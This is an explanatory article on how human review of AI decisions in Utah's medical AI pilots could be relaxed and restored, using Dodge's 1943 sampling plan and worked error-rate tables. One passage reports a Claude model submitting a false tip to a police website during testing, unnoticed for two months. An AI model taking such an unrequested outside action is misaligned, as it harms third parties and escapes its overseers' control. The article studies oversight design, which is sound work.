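Dose-escalation trials also wait for side effects to appear. In Utah, agreement is known as soon as physicians have read a case, but a patient may react badly to a cream weeks later. Nolla's first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks, which leaves some time for such reactions to appear. But a patient who enrolls on the last day of a stage, like a pipeline observation in a trial, counts toward the agreement rate before there is any information about side effects.

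In larger trials, a data monitoring committee examines the results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue. Its members are independent of the company running the trial. The board that stopped two drugs in the CAST heart trial had this role.

Utah divides the role of a monitoring committee among several bodies. The state's AI office and its licensing division must approve each new stage, and companies send them monthly reports. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says that an independent evaluation of Doctronic has begun. The slides also list a clinical trial framework among the long-term options for regulating medical AI. But one of the AI office's three official aims is to foster innovation, an interest a monitoring committee would not have.

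In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which licenses physicians, asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot and wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the request, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state kept the pilot running, noting that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. It later formed a working group with the board, and board members helped develop the acne pilot.

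### When to return to full review

Factories faced the same problem decades ago. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a continuous sampling plan for goods coming off a production line:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row have no defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of items, chosen at random.
3. When an inspector finds a defect, return to inspecting every item.

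If a proportion p of items is defective, the long-run share that inspectors examine is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

For an AI system, an item is a decision. Suppose full review continues until 100 decisions in a row are correct, and physicians then review 10%. The table compares this with a constant 10% sample:

| Decisions that are wrong | Share reviewed under Dodge's plan | Errors missed per 1,000 decisions | Errors missed with a constant 10% sample |
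|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 23% | 7.7 | 9 |
| 2% | 46% | 10.9 | 18 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.5 | 45 |

Review increases automatically as the system gets worse. As long as the system's error rate is steady, no more than about 11 errors per 1,000 decisions go unreviewed on average, however high that rate is. This assumes that errors occur independently and that reviewers recognize every error and correct it before it takes effect.

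Utah's acne pilot contains parts of this plan. It starts with full review and later moves to a sample of at least 10%. The system must not have missed a single "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the prescription or refer the patient, which resembles Dodge's requirement for an unbroken run. If there is a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every prescription.

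The published rules don't automatically restore full review after ordinary errors. If physicians disagreed with 15% of a monthly sample, they would only have to review those cases, though the state could still order full review or end the pilot. The rules also don't specify how many correct decisions the system would need before physicians could relax review a second time.

Dodge's plan would be impractical if every disagreement counted as a defect. If physicians disagreed with 5% of decisions, they would have to review about 3,400 on average before reaching 100 agreements in a row. A better definition of a defect would include only errors that could cause real harm. Utah already has a way to identify such errors. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the company had rated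 its disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale, and that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

### How long errors continue

When review comes after the decision, errors continue until someone checks. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) has criticized staged pilots like Utah's for making human review "episodic rather than continuous". The harm from these errors depends on the size of the sample and the time between reviews.

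Suppose a system issues 500 prescriptions a week and physicians review 10% of them. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, a weekly sample of 50 contains an error in about 40% of weeks, so the first discovery takes two and a half weeks on average. If physicians instead reviewed 200 prescriptions every four weeks, their workload would be the same, but the first discovery would take about four and a half weeks. The table shows the average number of wrong prescriptions issued by then:

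| Prescriptions that are wrong | Sample reviewed at once | Reviewed weekly | Reviewed every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 1% | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| 10% | 10 | 50 | 200 |

With immediate review of a 10% sample, the system makes ten errors on average for each one that physicians find, however rare errors are. Only a larger sample would reduce that number. More frequent reviews hardly help when errors are rare, because most samples contain none. The time between reviews matters far more when a system suddenly starts making many errors. A monthly sample is therefore reasonable for tracking a low, steady error rate but unsafe as the only protection against a sudden failure. Nolla's patients also have weekly check-ins and can reach a physician at any time, which may reveal a serious problem sooner.

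An incident at the AI developer Anthropic shows how long a single action can go unnoticed. In July 2026, during the company's testing and internal use of its Claude models, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harm was small, but a model that repeated such an action daily would have done so about 60 times in two months.

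Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, much as Dodge's plan requires a return to full inspection after a defect. But such a rule takes effect only after somebody finds the error, so taking two months to detect it delays the return to stricter control by two months.

### Approval before action or review after it

Approval in advance can prevent an error, while later review can only limit its consequences. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, c the chance that a reviewer notices, H the harm from an error and r the share of that harm that later review can still undo. If physicians would review every decision under either arrangement, advance approval prevents an additional

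p × c × H × (1 − r)

of harm per decision on average. If 1% of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of them and each error costs $1,000, the extra benefit is $4 per decision when later review can undo half of the harm. It is $8 when the harm is irreversible. An operator can compare these amounts with the cost of making people wait.

This favors relaxing review by type of action instead of for a whole system at once. A mildly irritating cream is easy to stop using, so later review preserves most of the benefit. A message to the police cannot be unsent, so an agent should need approval to send one long after it is allowed to do routine work without approval. Utah chooses its pilots on a similar principle. The state demands more evidence when a mistake would be more harmful or harder to undo, and no pilot so far covers controlled substances.

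Advance approval works only if reviewers stay attentive. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour. Physicians who approve nearly everything an AI system recommends face a similar task, and errors become rarer as the system improves.

Inattention also makes the system look better than it is. Suppose 10% of a system's prescriptions are unsuitable and a tired physician notices only half of these. The physician then agrees with 95% of prescriptions, enough to meet Nolla's target for less review. If two physicians each notice half independently, at least one objects to 7.5% of prescriptions, so both agree with only 92.5% and the system misses the target. A second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same errors or if one sees the other's approval first.

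An operator can measure reviewers' attention by adding fictitious cases with known errors to the queue, with a safeguard that keeps them from reaching any pharmacy. If reviewers catch only 10 of 20 planted errors, a 95% agreement rate is not a good reason to reduce review. Under Utah's plan, independent auditors check decision records and test the system's safeguards, but the published rules do not require a similar test of the physicians.
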